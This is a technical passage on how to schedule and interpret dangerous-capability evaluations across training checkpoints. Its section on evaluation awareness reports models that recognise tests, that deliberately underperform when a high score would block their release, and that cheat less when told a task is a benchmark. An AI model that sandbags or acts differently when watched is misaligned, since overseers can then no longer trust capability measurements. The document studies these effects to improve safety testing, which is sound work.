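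Theory also gives a reason to expect this pattern on long tasks. *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (2026) analyses a simplified version of training on tasks with different numbers of steps. Until the model can produce a correct long solution, its only rewards come from lucky guesses, which give training no useful direction. Once correct solutions are frequent enough to produce a noticeable reward, the score rises quickly. Agent tests of dangerous capabilities often involve many steps, so they may be more prone to jumps than short quizzes.

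*PolyPythias* (2025), which covers Pythia runs with ten seeds at each of five sizes, finds that language modelling is largely stable across seeds, with some exceptions. The ability that a safety team is looking for could be one of those exceptions.

### Why the average curve describes no single run

Suppose many runs each jump from 0 to 100%, and the share that have jumped by a given amount of compute follows the example run's curve, reaching half at 3.2 × 10^24 FLOP. Their average score is then exactly the smooth logistic curve with a slope of 4, although no run ever scores 50%.

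A developer who uses this average as a guess would test a new run at 1.3 × 10^24 and 7.7 × 10^24 FLOP, where the average scores are 18% and 82%. In about 65% of runs, the model would fail the first test and pass the second, which places the jump within a sixfold range of compute. It would pass both tests in about 18% of runs and fail both in another 18%. Asking more questions at the two checkpoints wouldn't narrow the range in any of these cases.

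Averaging over test items can hide jumps in the same way. Baherwani and colleagues found that a single model learned different examples of the same task at different times. The average score on hundreds of such items can rise smoothly even if the model learns each one suddenly, so the smooth curves in the previous section don't rule out sudden learning. Averaging does less to smooth scores on a test of one dangerous ability. If all its tasks depend on the same missing skill, their scores may jump together.

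### What a steep curve does to a design

On a test with a known floor of 0 and ceiling of 1, one question at a checkpoint provides Fisher information of

s²P(1 − P)

about the midpoint, where s is the slope and P the expected score. This is at least half its maximum when P is between 15% and 85%. In log compute, that window is 3.53/s wide, so doubling the slope halves it.

The maximum information grows with the square of the slope, so a test inside a narrow window is extremely informative, but the window is much easier to miss. The table assumes the two-point design from earlier and 154 checkpoints spaced evenly in log compute over the example run. The last column shows the design's efficiency when the guessed midpoint is off by a factor of 1.8 in compute.

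| Slope, in logits per tenfold increase | Width of the window, as a factor in compute | Checkpoints in the window | D-efficiency with a wrong midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 7.6 | about 45 | 86% |
| 8 | 2.8 | about 22 | 56% |
| 16 | 1.7 | about 11 | 12% |
| 40 | 1.2 | 4 or 5 | 0.03% |
| 400 | 1.02 | 0 or 1 | practically 0% |

At a slope of 40, the wrong guess puts both tests about 10 logits from the midpoint, and the tester would need roughly 3,000 times as many questions to make up for it.

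If the capability appears in a true jump, the fitted slope and its standard error mean little. The useful result is the interval between the last checkpoint that fails and the first that passes. The four-point D-optimal design is poor at narrowing this interval. In the example run, its first and last intervals each span a 17-fold range of compute. Four tests spaced evenly in log compute leave tenfold intervals, and six leave fourfold intervals.

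Statisticians have a separate theory for this problem. *Change-point estimation under adaptive sampling* (Lan, Banerjee and Michailidis, 2009) studies how to locate a jump with a fixed number of noisy measurements. If an experimenter spreads n measurements over the whole range, the error in the estimated location shrinks in proportion to 1/n. If the experimenter uses some of them to find the rough location and takes the rest in a narrower range around it, the error shrinks faster, in proportion to 1/n^(1+γ), where γ is between 0 and 1 and depends on how quickly the narrower range shrinks as n grows.

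The first round must point to the right place. *M-estimation in multistage sampling procedures* (2014), which studies a similar two-round method, notes that if the second range misses the jump, the measured part of the curve is flat. The experimenter then learns only that the jump is somewhere else.

### Finding one step among 154 checkpoints

When training has finished, a tester can find a single jump by bisection. The tester evaluates the middle checkpoint, then repeats the search in the earlier half if the model passes or the later half if it fails. Programmers use the same method to find which change introduced a bug. With 154 checkpoints there are 155 possible answers, because the ability may never appear. Seven tests can distinguish 128 answers and eight can distinguish 256, so eight are enough.

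Baherwani and colleagues searched this way after checking that the final model had the ability. Eight evenly spaced tests, including the first and last checkpoints, would leave gaps of about 22 checkpoints. In the part of a Pythia run where checkpoints are evenly spaced, that is 22,000 steps, or 15% of training.

Each bisection test depends on the previous result, so if each evaluation takes a month, the search takes eight months. Running several tests in parallel takes more tests but less time. A round of k tests can divide the remaining possibilities into k + 1 groups, which gives the following totals.

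| Rounds of testing | Tests needed to find the exact step |
|---|---|
| 1 | 154 |
| 2 | 23 |
| 3 | 14 |
| 5 | 9 |
| 8 | 8 |

Five rounds with at most two tests each require only one more test in total than full bisection. If the developer is limited to eight tests and two rounds, running four tests in each round narrows the jump's location to a range of about seven checkpoints, compared with 22 for a single round of evenly spaced tests.

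A good prior over when the ability appears can further reduce the number of tests. The first test should then be at the checkpoint that splits the prior probability in half, rather than at the middle checkpoint. If results from smaller models suggest that the ability appears early, the first test should be at an earlier checkpoint.

### When bisection fails

Bisection relies on every test result being right. If each test has a 10% chance of being wrong, all eight are right only 43% of the time, and a single mistake sends the search into the wrong part of the training run.

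Gretta and Price (2023), in *Sharp Noisy Binary Search with Monotonic Probabilities*, analysed searches with unreliable answers. Their method keeps a probability for every possible location, updates all of them after each answer, and tests next at the median when the target score is 50%. An early mistake therefore lowers the probability of the true location without ruling it out. For a fixed error rate r, the number of tests is roughly log₂ n divided by

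C = 1 + r log₂ r + (1 − r) log₂(1 − r).

Here n is the number of possible locations and C is the information in one answer, in bits. For r = 10%, C is 0.53, so searching 155 possible locations takes about 14 tests, plus a few more to be confident in the result.

When a jump is large, such as from 2% to 80%, a 50-question test will practically never give the wrong verdict. Gradual rises are harder because neighbouring checkpoints have nearly the same score. Gretta and Price handle these by accepting any checkpoint whose score is close enough to the target. With a target of 50% and a tolerance of 10 points, the leading term of their formula gives about 250 questions in total, but their method may switch checkpoints after every question, which is impractical when each checkpoint needs its own elicitation. Their theory also assumes independent errors, whereas repeated tests of one checkpoint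 share its random fluctuation and often use the same items.

A capability can also disappear after it is learned, which causes a different kind of failure. Li and Sreedhar (2026), in *Natural Ungrokking*, trained an 11.5-million-parameter model on web text and tested whether it used "she" after a girl's name, as in "Sue cried because". The model was right on 94% of the test items by step 925 and on almost none by step 3,500, although the training data still contained evidence for the rule. It had come to follow the text's general tendency to use "he", and the loss curve showed no sign of the change.

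Someone who tested the final checkpoint first would conclude that this model never learned the rule. The same rise and fall appeared in the smaller public Pythia models, but not in those with 410 million parameters or more. Baherwani and colleagues assumed there would be no such reversals and confirmed this for their tasks. Both results concern Pythia models, so whether bisection works can depend on the ability as well as the model.

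A model can also switch between solving and failing an individual task many times during training. In *Agentic-OPD*, Bian, Gong and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a 3-billion-parameter model to answer questions by searching Wikipedia, and tested all 100 checkpoints from the run. The last checkpoint solved 2,808 of the validation questions, but 4,553 were each solved by at least three checkpoints.

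The difference overstates how much ability the model lost. If every checkpoint has an independent 3% chance of solving a question, three or more of 100 checkpoints would solve it 58% of the time. Still, bisecting on a single question from this run could easily lead to the wrong point in training. Using the average over many questions would be safer.

Bisection can't be used in live monitoring, because it needs a checkpoint from after the jump, and none exists until the jump has happened. Statisticians call this problem sequential change detection, and its aim is to raise an alarm soon after a change. Lan and colleagues distinguish it from the problem they study. With tests at every fourfold increase in compute, a jump just after one test stays hidden until compute has quadrupled. If jumps are equally likely anywhere on the log scale, the typical delay is a doubling of compute, plus the time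 the evaluation takes.

### Warning signs before a jump

A precursor could help during live monitoring if it appears before the ability does and takes little compute to measure at every checkpoint. Howe (2026) tested this idea in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* on induction, the ability to continue a sequence that appeared earlier in the text. Induction has a well-known precursor, an attention head that attends to the previous token.

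Howe trained 30 two-layer transformers on an artificial language, with the same settings but different seeds. Induction appeared between steps 5,650 and 7,400. The latest onset was only 1.31 times the earliest, a much narrower spread than in Baherwani and colleagues' copying task. The alarm went off when the previous-token head's strength passed a fixed threshold. The median warning was 975 steps, about 15% of the training time before induction appeared.

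The alarms came in nearly the same order as induction appeared, with a rank correlation of 0.977. A rule based on training loss had the same correlation, but its median warning was only 50 steps, so it detected the jump while it was already happening.

To measure false alarms, Howe also needed runs in which induction would never appear. Ten of these runs used training data with no repetition, so the models had nothing to learn induction from. Five others used single-layer models, which can't implement it. The previous-token alarm never went off in the ten runs without repetition, and the single-layer runs gave no alarms either.

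Howe then fixed the rule and tested it on two new settings, recording the forecast before the new runs existed. The rule predicted that induction would appear 825 to 1,125 steps after the alarm. This was right for all 10 runs with a wider model and less repetition, and for 9 of 10 runs with a different artificial language. The rule raised no false alarms on three blocked runs in either setting.

A further test showed how a precursor can mislead. Howe designed a language in which looking at the previous token helped with ordinary prediction, then blocked induction as before. The previous-token head formed anyway, and the simple rule gave a false alarm on all 10 blocked runs. In the original language, the head had been useful mainly for induction, so its appearance was a reliable sign that induction would follow.

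Howe fixed this by requiring two signals at the same evaluation, the previous-token head and a slight improvement in the behaviour itself. On the same 10 runs, the combined rule gave no false alarms and a median warning of 1,900 steps. Howe also reports no false alarms across all 33 blocked runs in the project, using the appropriate version of the rule for each. With that many runs, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 9%, and the runs included only the kinds that Howe had thought to build.

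The delay of about 975 steps also depended on the training settings. Halving either the learning rate or the batch size more than doubled it. Across 80 runs, the delay was closer to a fixed proportion of the alarm step, with induction appearing at about 1.19 times that step. A third blind test, at a new learning rate, supported this ratio in all 5 runs. In a large run at constant speed, an alarm on day 30 would predict the ability on about day 36, much too soon to finish a month-long evaluation first.

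All these forecasts concern very small models and one well-understood ability. Howe found the same order of events in public checkpoints from Pythia and two generations of OLMo, but these have too few comparable runs to test the timing of individual forecasts. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026) reports that a different internal signal rises when attention circuits form, or earlier, in three models of about a billion parameters. The length of the warning varied with the data, the architecture and the spacing of the checkpoints. Some of the heads that were strongest when the induction circuit formed had almost stopped contributing by the end of training, so a monitor that followed only those heads could miss that the ability remained.

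For most dangerous capabilities, nobody knows of a precursor. A frontier developer also usually has only one full-scale run and no blocked runs for measuring false alarms. In earlier experiments on other small networks, Howe tried a general-purpose signal that didn't depend on a known mechanism. It seemed to give 34,200 steps of warning, but it produced false alarms on new runs and had mostly been detecting changes the experimenter had made to the training.

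## Do checkpoints from one run measure the same thing?

Changes in training can distort test scores, as they distorted Howe's general-purpose signal. The growth curves fitted so far assume that a test measures the same quantity in the same way at every checkpoint. In a real run, the score also depends on the learning-rate schedule, the stage of training, how well the model follows instructions, and whether it recognizes a test. Unlike random noise, the resulting errors can't be reduced by adding questions to the test.

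### Checkpoints without the final decay

The learning rate controls how far the weights move at each step, and developers usually lower it to near zero by the end of a run. Under cosine decay, a common schedule, the rate at step t of a run with T steps is

η = η_min + ½(η_max − η_min)(1 + cos(πt/T)).

If a cosine schedule decays the learning rate to zero, the rate a quarter of the way through the run is still 85% of its peak. In a run planned to end at that step, the rate would already be zero. *Survey of Optimizers* (2026) points out that the planned length T affects every step, so checkpoints from runs with different planned lengths aren't equivalent.

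In the example run, the two inner D-optimal checkpoints come 1.7% and 5.8% of the way through training, when a cosine schedule would still have the learning rate above 99% of its peak. The four-point design would therefore compare three models saved after almost no learning-rate decay with one saved after the full decay.

*EvoLM* (Qi, Nie and colleagues, 2025) measured the difference this makes. It compared models trained on 20 billion and 40 billion tokens with a complete schedule to checkpoints taken at the same token counts from a 160-billion-token run. All four then had the same short fine-tuning on question-and-answer examples. The table gives their average on standard language tests and their scores on the two easiest levels of the MATH competition problems. "Any of 16" counts a problem as solved if at least one of 16 attempts is right.

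| Model | Language tests | Level 1, one answer | Level 1, any of 16 | Level 2, one answer | Level 2, any of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 billion tokens, full run | 46.43% | 2.75% | 17.85% | 3.36% | 15.10% |
| 20 billion tokens, mid-run | 46.07% | 2.52% | 11.44% | 1.90% | 12.64% |
| 40 billion tokens, full run | 49.38% | 2.97% | 17.96% | 3.36% | 14.88% |
| 40 billion tokens, mid-run | 49.06% | 1.37% | 9.38% | 2.68% | 8.72% |

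The mid-run checkpoints scored lower in every column. On the language tests, the gap is only about a ninth of the gain from doubling the data. On the mathematics problems with 16 attempts, it is much larger, at 0.2 to 0.75 logits. With a slope of 4 logits per tenfold increase in compute, errors of that size would make the midpoint appear 13% to 54% later than it is. The single-answer scores are weak evidence because 2.75% and 2.52% of the 437 Level 1 problems differ by only one correct answer, 12 against 11. Qi and colleagues attribute the gap to data repetition as well as the missing decay, and they had only one run of each kind, so decay alone may account for less than the full gap.

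This error is dangerous for a safety team because someone who stole a mid-run checkpoint could finish the decay and get a more capable model than the one the team tested.

Testing different checkpoints can't correct this, because every checkpoint before the decay has the same problem. The remedy is to resume training from a saved checkpoint and lower the learning rate to zero over a short extra run, while the main run continues at a constant rate. *Survey of Optimizers* describes an interpretation in which the model moves along a river valley. A high learning rate carries it along the valley floor but also makes it bounce between the steep sides, and the decay reduces the bouncing.

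In *Scaling Laws and Compute-Optimal Training Beyond Fixed Training Durations*, Hägele and colleagues (2024) found that a constant learning rate followed by a decay over the final 20% of steps almost exactly matched the best cosine schedule. On a run of 20 billion tokens, a decay over just 5% nearly matched it. According to *Training Dynamics of the Cooldown Stage in Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rate Scheduler* (2025), 20% is the common choice. *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) uses about the same proportion to finish eight models from saved checkpoints. Its schedule multiplies the peak rate by 1 − √u, where u is the completed fraction of the decay, so the rate halves in the first quarter of the decay.

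The compute needed for branches depends heavily on which checkpoints are tested. If each branch adds 20% to the compute its checkpoint has used, branches from the first three D-optimal checkpoints in the example run use 1.5% of the run's compute. The fourth checkpoint is the end of the run and needs no branch. Testing every tenth of 100 equally spaced checkpoints would require nine branches and use 90% of the run's compute. Late branches can also cause long delays. A 20% branch started halfway through a three-month run would occupy the same hardware for nine days.

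The extra steps also train the model further. A branch that adds 20% more compute should raise the score by about 0.3 logits at a slope of 4, even if the decay has no effect. The tester should therefore plot the result at the compute where the branch ended, or start the branch at 83% of the intended compute. If the engineers saved the weights without the optimizer's state, the branch has to start with a fresh optimizer state.

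### When the training changes stage

After general pretraining, developers often switch to more selective text with extra mathematics and code (mid-training), then fine-tune the model on example answers, and then use reinforcement learning. Each change can shift the capability curve.

The later stages take up almost no space on a log-compute axis. *EngGPT2* (Ciarfaglia, Cipolla and colleagues, 2026) describes an Italian model with 16 billion parameters. Pretraining used 5.5 × 10^22 FLOP, and everything afterwards used about 1.8 × 10^21, or 3% of the total. That is 0.014 units of x, over which a curve with a slope of 4 would rise by 0.06 logits. But those stages took about 18 of the project's 41 days, and a schedule based only on log compute could include just one test in that period, at the end.

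*No Second Run* (2026), a report by SII and Xinxu AI on training a 30-billion-parameter model called 801, shows a clear jump in benchmark scores. From step 123,000 to step 210,000, the average on 22 benchmarks barely changed, from 60.96 to 60.76. The team then changed the data mixture and a setting for how the model encodes token positions, while keeping the learning rate constant. By step 225,000, the average was 64.05, a gain of 3.3 points for 7% more compute. The previous 70% increase in compute had produced no gain. Because the team made both changes at once, we can't tell from the scores which one mattered. A similar pair of changes at step 240,000 produced no visible jump, so a change of stage is a reason to check for a jump but doesn't guarantee one.

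Qi and colleagues found a larger effect on one subject, mathematics. They fine-tuned a one-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems, with and without a middle stage of 50 billion tokens of mostly mathematical text. Accuracy on grade-school problems was 21.01% with the middle stage and 6.04% without it, a difference of 1.4 logits. At a slope of 4, the extra compute alone would account for about 0.5 logits.

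The simplest way to model a jump is an offset. With z for the distance from the midpoint in logits, as before,

z = s(x − m) + δD,

where D is 0 before the change and 1 after it, and δ is the size of the jump. Each further change of stage gets its own δ and D.

Leaving out the offset distorts the other parameters. Suppose the tester uses the two-point design on the example run, at 1.3 × 10^24 and 7.7 × 10^24 FLOP, and a change between the two tests adds 1 logit. The expected scores are then 18% and 93%. A single logistic curve fits both scores perfectly, but its slope is 5.3 instead of 4, and its midpoint of 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP matches neither the old stage's midpoint (3.2 × 10^24) nor the new stage's (1.8 × 10^24).

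Better placement does solve this problem, because the developer knows when the change will happen. The offset is one more parameter and needs at least one more checkpoint. If the floor and ceiling are known, and two of the three tests are in the old stage, the determinant is

det M = w₁w₂w₃ × g₁g₂g₃ × (z₂ − z₁)².

This is the earlier two-point formula multiplied by the weight and the g of the third test. A D-optimal schedule therefore keeps the original pair if the old stage is long enough to contain both points. It puts the third test where the model scores closest to 50% in the new stage. This schedule assumes the slope is the same in both stages. Testing once just before the change and once just after avoids that assumption.

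An offset is too simple when the new stage has its own growth curve. In Qi and colleagues' experiments, accuracy after fine-tuning rose from about 5% with 2 billion tokens of mid-training to 12% with 32 billion, then levelled off. A developer could fit a separate curve for that stage, with x as the logarithm of the tokens used since the stage began. Estimating a separate midpoint and slope requires at least two tests within the stage, or at least four if the floor and ceiling are also unknown.

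The size of a jump can also depend on earlier training and on the metric. Reinforcement learning raised scores more after more mid-training, and sometimes lowered them when there had been no mid-training. When Qi and colleagues extended reinforcement learning beyond four passes through the data, the share of problems solved in at least one of 16 attempts fell, while single-answer accuracy kept rising until 8 to 16 passes. An offset taken from an earlier model is therefore a weak guide if the developer has changed the training recipe.

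### When early checkpoints can't follow the test

Even if an early checkpoint has learned an answer, it may fail the question because it doesn't follow the instructions. Bharadwaj and Kirk (2026), in *tracing eval awareness emergence through training of olmo 3*, prompted five pretraining checkpoints of an open 32-billion-parameter model to reason in a set format before answering. The share of responses that completed the format rose from 0% at the start of pretraining to 68% at the end.

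If a grading program marks every badly formatted answer as wrong, the measured score is the model's ability multiplied by its rate of following the format. If the model can answer half the questions correctly throughout training, but its rate of following the format rises from 10% to 68%, the score rises from 5% to 34% with no change in ability.

The 801 team met a related problem when it tested checkpoints with several protocols: asking directly, showing a few worked examples first, and measuring the probability the model assigns to the right answer. On HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, the scores and the ranking of the protocols both changed during pretraining. A tester who used only the protocol that scored best at one checkpoint would underestimate the model's ability at others. The team's rule is to run every available protocol at each checkpoint and take the highest score.

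Using each checkpoint's best score across protocols introduces its own bias, because the highest of several noisy scores tends to be too high. HumanEval has 164 problems, so a score of 50% has a standard error of 3.9 points. If three protocols are equally good and their errors are independent, the highest of their scores will be 3.3 points too high on average. Testing them on the same problems correlates their errors, and a correlation of 0.75 would halve the bias. The bias nearly disappears where one protocol is clearly the best, so it varies along the curve. It also grows with the number of protocols, so trying more of them on later checkpoints produces some apparent growth that isn't real.

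The tester can avoid most of this by splitting the items, choosing the protocol on one half and reporting its score on the other, though the standard error is then larger. When testing whether a model has crossed a danger threshold, the plain maximum may still be preferable, because overestimating capability is the safer error.

Fine-tuning each checkpoint before the test deals with the instruction problem more directly. The 801 team did this for 23 checkpoints, using a small mixture of mathematics, science, code and instructions. Between steps 123,000 and 210,000, where the untuned scores were flat, the tuned scores rose from 65.34 to 66.83. Between steps 243,000 and 345,000, the tuned scores rose from 70.54 to 72.93, while the untuned scores rose from 64.59 to 65.21. Only the trends are comparable, because the two kinds of score come from different benchmarks. The team also did not repeat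 the fine-tuning with other seeds. Still, someone who tested only untuned checkpoints could easily have placed the plateau too early. Each fine-tuning pass used 6.33 billion tokens, and all the fine-tuning together used about 2% as many tokens as the training run.

The team gave the earlier checkpoints two passes through the fine-tuning mixture and the later ones one, because early checkpoints follow instructions less well. This is a reasonable way to elicit their capabilities, but it makes scores before and after the switch not directly comparable. The tuned score rose from 66.83 to 69.62 across the change of stage at step 210,000, and that rise combines the effects of new training data and a different amount of fine-tuning. Fine-tuning a few checkpoints from each stage with both one and two passes would separate the two effects.

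The same fine-tuning can also affect checkpoints differently. *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (2026) finds that later pretraining checkpoints lose more of their other abilities when fine-tuned. Standard elicitation may therefore understate a dangerous ability in late checkpoints if that ability lies outside the fine-tuning data. It may also understate early checkpoints, because they haven't learned to follow instructions. The final learning-rate decay may make late checkpoints lose even more when fine-tuned. In one of the paper's experiments, the loss became more sensitive to small changes in the weights as the learning rate fell, although a follow-up on a three-billion-parameter model was too short to be conclusive.

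Checkpoint placement can help detect an elicitation error but cannot fix it. If two elicitation methods agree at an early, a middle and a late checkpoint, the tester has some reason to use the cheaper one at the checkpoints in between.

### When later models recognize the test

A model may recognize that it is being tested and behave differently as a result, which researchers call evaluation awareness. This is the most awkward of these errors because it tends to increase with capability, and nobody knows in advance when it will start to matter.

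Unlike random errors, which average out, an error from test awareness pushes the scores in the same direction at every checkpoint that has it, and pushes harder as the model improves. Suppose that after 10^24 FLOP in the example run, awareness lowers the measured ability by 1 logit for every tenfold increase in compute. The measured distance from the midpoint is then

4(x − 24.5) − (x − 24) = 3(x − 24.67).

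From that point on, this is another exact logistic curve, with a slope of 3 instead of 4 and a midpoint at 4.6 × 10^24 FLOP instead of 3.2 × 10^24. A logistic curve fitted only to tests after 10^24 FLOP would therefore show no misfit, however many tests there were.

Awareness of being tested seems to grow during training, though not steadily. Bharadwaj and Kirk gave checkpoints 444 harmful requests, eight times each, and counted how often the model mentioned in its reasoning that it might be in a test. The rate was about 1.2% at the end of pretraining. It was high throughout fine-tuning on example answers, fell sharply after training on preferences between pairs of answers, and then rose by about half during reinforcement learning. The effect on refusals was noisy.

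*Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) reports a steeper rise. During one stretch of reinforcement learning for OpenAI's o3, the share of alignment tests in which the model's output identified the situation as an alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6%. That share stayed at zero on capability tests, which is somewhat reassuring for capability curves, but broader reasoning about grading and oversight increased on both kinds of test. One scenario included information that a high score on a set of questions would block the model's release. The share of attempts in which the model deliberately underperformed rose from 1.7% late in that training to 10.8% in the released model. If every such attempt failed, a model with a true score of 80% would score almost 9 points lower.

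Evaluation awareness also differs between models. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) finds that it grows as a power of model size in models from 0.27 billion to 70 billion parameters. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (November 2026), peralice took a task that tempts models to cheat and added one sentence saying that it was part of a benchmark. Cheating fell from 34% to 7% of attempts for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, but only from 57% to 53% for its predecessor, Fable 5.1. peralice calls the results very tentative, and they cover only one task, but a correction estimated on the older model would clearly have been wrong for the newer one.

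The direction of the error is uncertain too. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes mixed evidence on whether awareness changes behaviour. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found that six models did worse in safety evaluations than in comparable real use. Telling a model only that it was being tested made no significant difference. Telling it the test's purpose shifted its results substantially, in opposite directions depending on whether the stated purpose was correct. Most of this evidence concerns how models behave rather than what they can do, so the size of the error on dangerous-capability tests is still largely unknown.

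Developers don't always publish the information needed to correct for evaluation awareness. Anthropic reported that awareness of a test shaped a real choice in 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out that the company gave little or no estimate of how much this changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

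Reading a model's reasoning may be becoming a less reliable way to find out whether it suspected a test. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests frontier models before their release, and its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) concludes from that testing that several properties that let people oversee AI agents are weakening. In the accompanying paper, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some are weakening faster than they had expected. If later models also state their suspicions less often, a tester who discards only the attempts that mention a test will remove less of the error at the checkpoints where it is largest.

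Placing more tests before reinforcement learning would reduce the problem in some runs but miss whatever the model learns afterwards. Fine-tuning an early checkpoint can itself introduce awareness of being tested. In the OLMo 3 fine-tuning data, 21% of the example answers to a set of safety prompts mentioned the possibility of a test, so a team should check its elicitation data for such text.

Otherwise the tester has to address the problem through measurement. At each chosen checkpoint, the tester can run the same tasks in two versions, one that looks like a test and one as close as possible to ordinary use, and compare the scores. This comparison relies on the model's behavior rather than its statements about its situation. It roughly doubles the number of attempts. The tester should record the difference in scores as a separate curve, because the difference at one checkpoint doesn't carry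 over to the next.

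## Which schedule suits a developer watching for a danger threshold?

A developer whose safety policy sets a danger threshold mainly needs to know how much compute the model has used when its score first passes that threshold. The slope and midpoint of the capability curve are useful mainly for estimating that amount. Overestimating it is worse than underestimating it, because a developer that acts too early pays for safeguards it didn't yet need, while one that acts too late has been training and storing a dangerous model under ordinary security. D-optimality gives no extra weight to avoiding late estimates.

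### The crossing point and its variance

Write τ for the threshold and γ = ln[τ/(1 − τ)] for its logit. On a logistic curve from 0 to 1, the score reaches τ at

x_τ = m + γ/s.

With a threshold of 20%, γ is −1.386, and the example run crosses it at 1.4 × 10^24 FLOP.

The delta method turns the uncertainty in m and s into uncertainty in x_τ, using the derivatives of x_τ, which are 1 for the midpoint and −γ/s² for the slope:

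Var(x_τ) ≈ Var(m) + (γ²/s⁴)Var(s) − (2γ/s²)Cov(m, s).

Inserting the inverse information matrix for N right-or-wrong questions gives

Var(x_τ) ≈ [1/T + (γ − z̄)²/S] / (Ns²).

Here T is the sum of wg over the tested checkpoints, where w is a checkpoint's share of the questions and g is P(1 − P), z̄ is the average position of the tests in logits, weighted by wg, and S is the sum of wg(z − z̄)². The 1/T term is the uncertainty at the centre of the tests. The other term is the uncertainty added by extrapolating from there to the crossing with an uncertain slope, and it is zero if the tests are centred on the crossing.

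A c-optimal design minimizes this variance. Elfving's theorem gives a way to find it with a drawing, which *Experimental Designs for Accelerated Degradation Tests Based on Linear Mixed Effects Models* (2021) describes in general form. For this curve, the drawing has a point at (√g, z√g) for each checkpoint, the mirror image of each point through the origin, and a rubber band stretched around them all. A ray runs from the origin in the direction (1, γ). If it meets the band at one of these points, all the questions go to that point's checkpoint. If it meets the band between two points, the questions are divided between their checkpoints.

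For thresholds between 8.3% and 91.7%, the ray meets a single point, the crossing. Outside that range, the design always uses the checkpoints that score 8.3% and 91.7%, in proportions that depend on the threshold.

| Threshold | c-optimal design | Efficiency of the two-point D-optimal design for the crossing |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 76% of questions where the model scores 8.3%, 24% where it scores 91.7% | 71% |
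| 5% | 91% where it scores 8.3%, 9% where it scores 91.7% | 62% |
| 20% | All where it scores 20% | 50% |
| 50% | All where it scores 50% | 58% |

The design in the 5% row gives the most precise estimate of an early crossing, but too late for a safety team to act on it. In the example run, the score passes 5% at 5.8 × 10^23 FLOP, but the design puts nine-tenths of the questions at 7.9 × 10^23 FLOP because a model that fails 95% of the questions gives too little information.

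The single-point designs require the tester to know the crossing in advance, and they can't estimate the slope needed to correct a wrong guess. In *Design Issues for Generalized Linear Models*, Khuri, Mukherjee and colleagues (2006) describe a sequential rule, due to C. F. J. Wu, that refits the curve after each result and tests next at the newly estimated crossing. They also warn, about an older method of the same kind, that clustering measurements around the crossing gives a poor estimate of the slope, and therefore an imprecise estimate of the crossing in small samples. Averaging over a prior spreads the tests out again. For a 95% threshold, with a slope known only to lie between 2 and 4 and a midpoint uncertain by about 1.5 logits either way, their best design puts 78% of the questions at a point at the high end, 13% at one near the middle and 8% at one at the low end. For a 5% threshold,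 the design is mirrored.

### How much does D-optimality give up?

*A Study on the Optimal Design of Isothermal Experiments in Predictive Microbiology* (Muñoz del Río, Casero-Alonso and Amo-Salas, 2025) models bacteria growing on mushrooms by combining a growth curve over time with a formula for how growth speeds up with temperature. The model has five unknown parameters, but food scientists mostly want the two that describe the effect of temperature. The D-optimal design for all five was only 1.5% as efficient at estimating those two as a design made for them. Taken literally, it would need 67 times as many measurements to estimate them equally well.

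That figure is hard to reconcile with theory. Under a D-optimal design for p parameters, d(x) never exceeds p. Together with Elfving's theorem, this implies that the design is at least 1/p efficient for any single combination of the parameters, which is 20% with five parameters. The paper mentions that its algorithm can have trouble converging on c-optimal designs, so a numerical problem may be responsible. The paper's other results show a much smaller loss of efficiency. When the temperature was fixed and only the measurement times were free, D-optimal designs were 80% to 82% efficient for estimating the maximum growth rate, compared with 44% to 47% for the schedule that experimenters had used.

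For the two-parameter capability curve, the same bound is 50%, and the 20% threshold in the table is almost exactly at that bound. If the guessed curve is right, a developer who uses the D-optimal design therefore needs at most twice as many questions as necessary. With 1,000 questions in total, the standard error of the crossing is about 7% in compute instead of 5%, a difference that would change few safety decisions.

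### Telling rival curves apart

An error in the assumed shape can matter much more, and some designs look for such errors directly. Dette and Titoff (2009), in *Optimal discrimination designs*, analyse a criterion that Atkinson and Fedorov introduced in 1975, called T-optimality. The tester specifies one curve completely, η(x), and lets a rival curve η₂(x, θ) fit the data as well as it can. A T-optimal design maximizes the misfit that remains:

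Δ = minimum over θ of the sum of w[η(x) − η₂(x, θ)]².

For small departures from the rival curve, this also maximizes the chance that a standard statistical test will detect the difference. Dette and Titoff prove that the best points to evaluate are where the two curves are furthest apart, after the rival has been adjusted to make the largest gap between them as small as possible.

In the earlier example, the capability levels off at 50% but the tester assumes a ceiling of 100%. If noise is equal at every score, the T-optimal design places tests at about 4.5 × 10^23, 6.6 × 10^24 and 10^26 FLOP, with 39%, 42% and 19% of the budget. The best-fitting curve with a 100% ceiling misses all three scores by about 11 points. With the two-point D-optimal design, as before, a curve with that ceiling fits both scores exactly.

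To choose these points, the tester has to specify the suspected curve in full, and they are no longer the best points if the real ceiling is 80%. *Robust T-optimal discriminating designs* (2013) calls this sensitivity an important drawback and develops versions that allow for uncertainty about the parameters. Dette and Titoff show that T-optimal designs often have too few points to estimate every parameter of the larger model.

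Reserving a few tests to check the fit is simpler than using a T-optimal design and doesn't require specifying an alternative curve. If two of ten tests go where the assumed curve predicts little change, such as the supposed plateau, the other eight still provide 80% of the information. The two reserved tests are less sensitive to any particular alternative than a T-optimal design, but a developer rarely knows which alternative to test for.

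### How long can a crossing go unnoticed?

If the developer can't trust its curve at all, the longest delay equals the largest gap in the schedule, and even spacing makes that gap as small as possible. *The Critical Horizon* (2026), which studies where to place inspections in production lines and long chains of reasoning, arrives at the same rule when information fades at a constant rate from step to step.

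If some crossings are more likely than others, engineers who schedule inspections of machinery have a useful formula. Kaio and Osaki (1988), in *Inspection policies*, consider a machine whose failure only an inspection can reveal. Each inspection costs c, and each unit of time with an undetected failure costs k. If r is the current failure rate, the best number of inspections per unit of time is approximately

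n = √(kr/2c).

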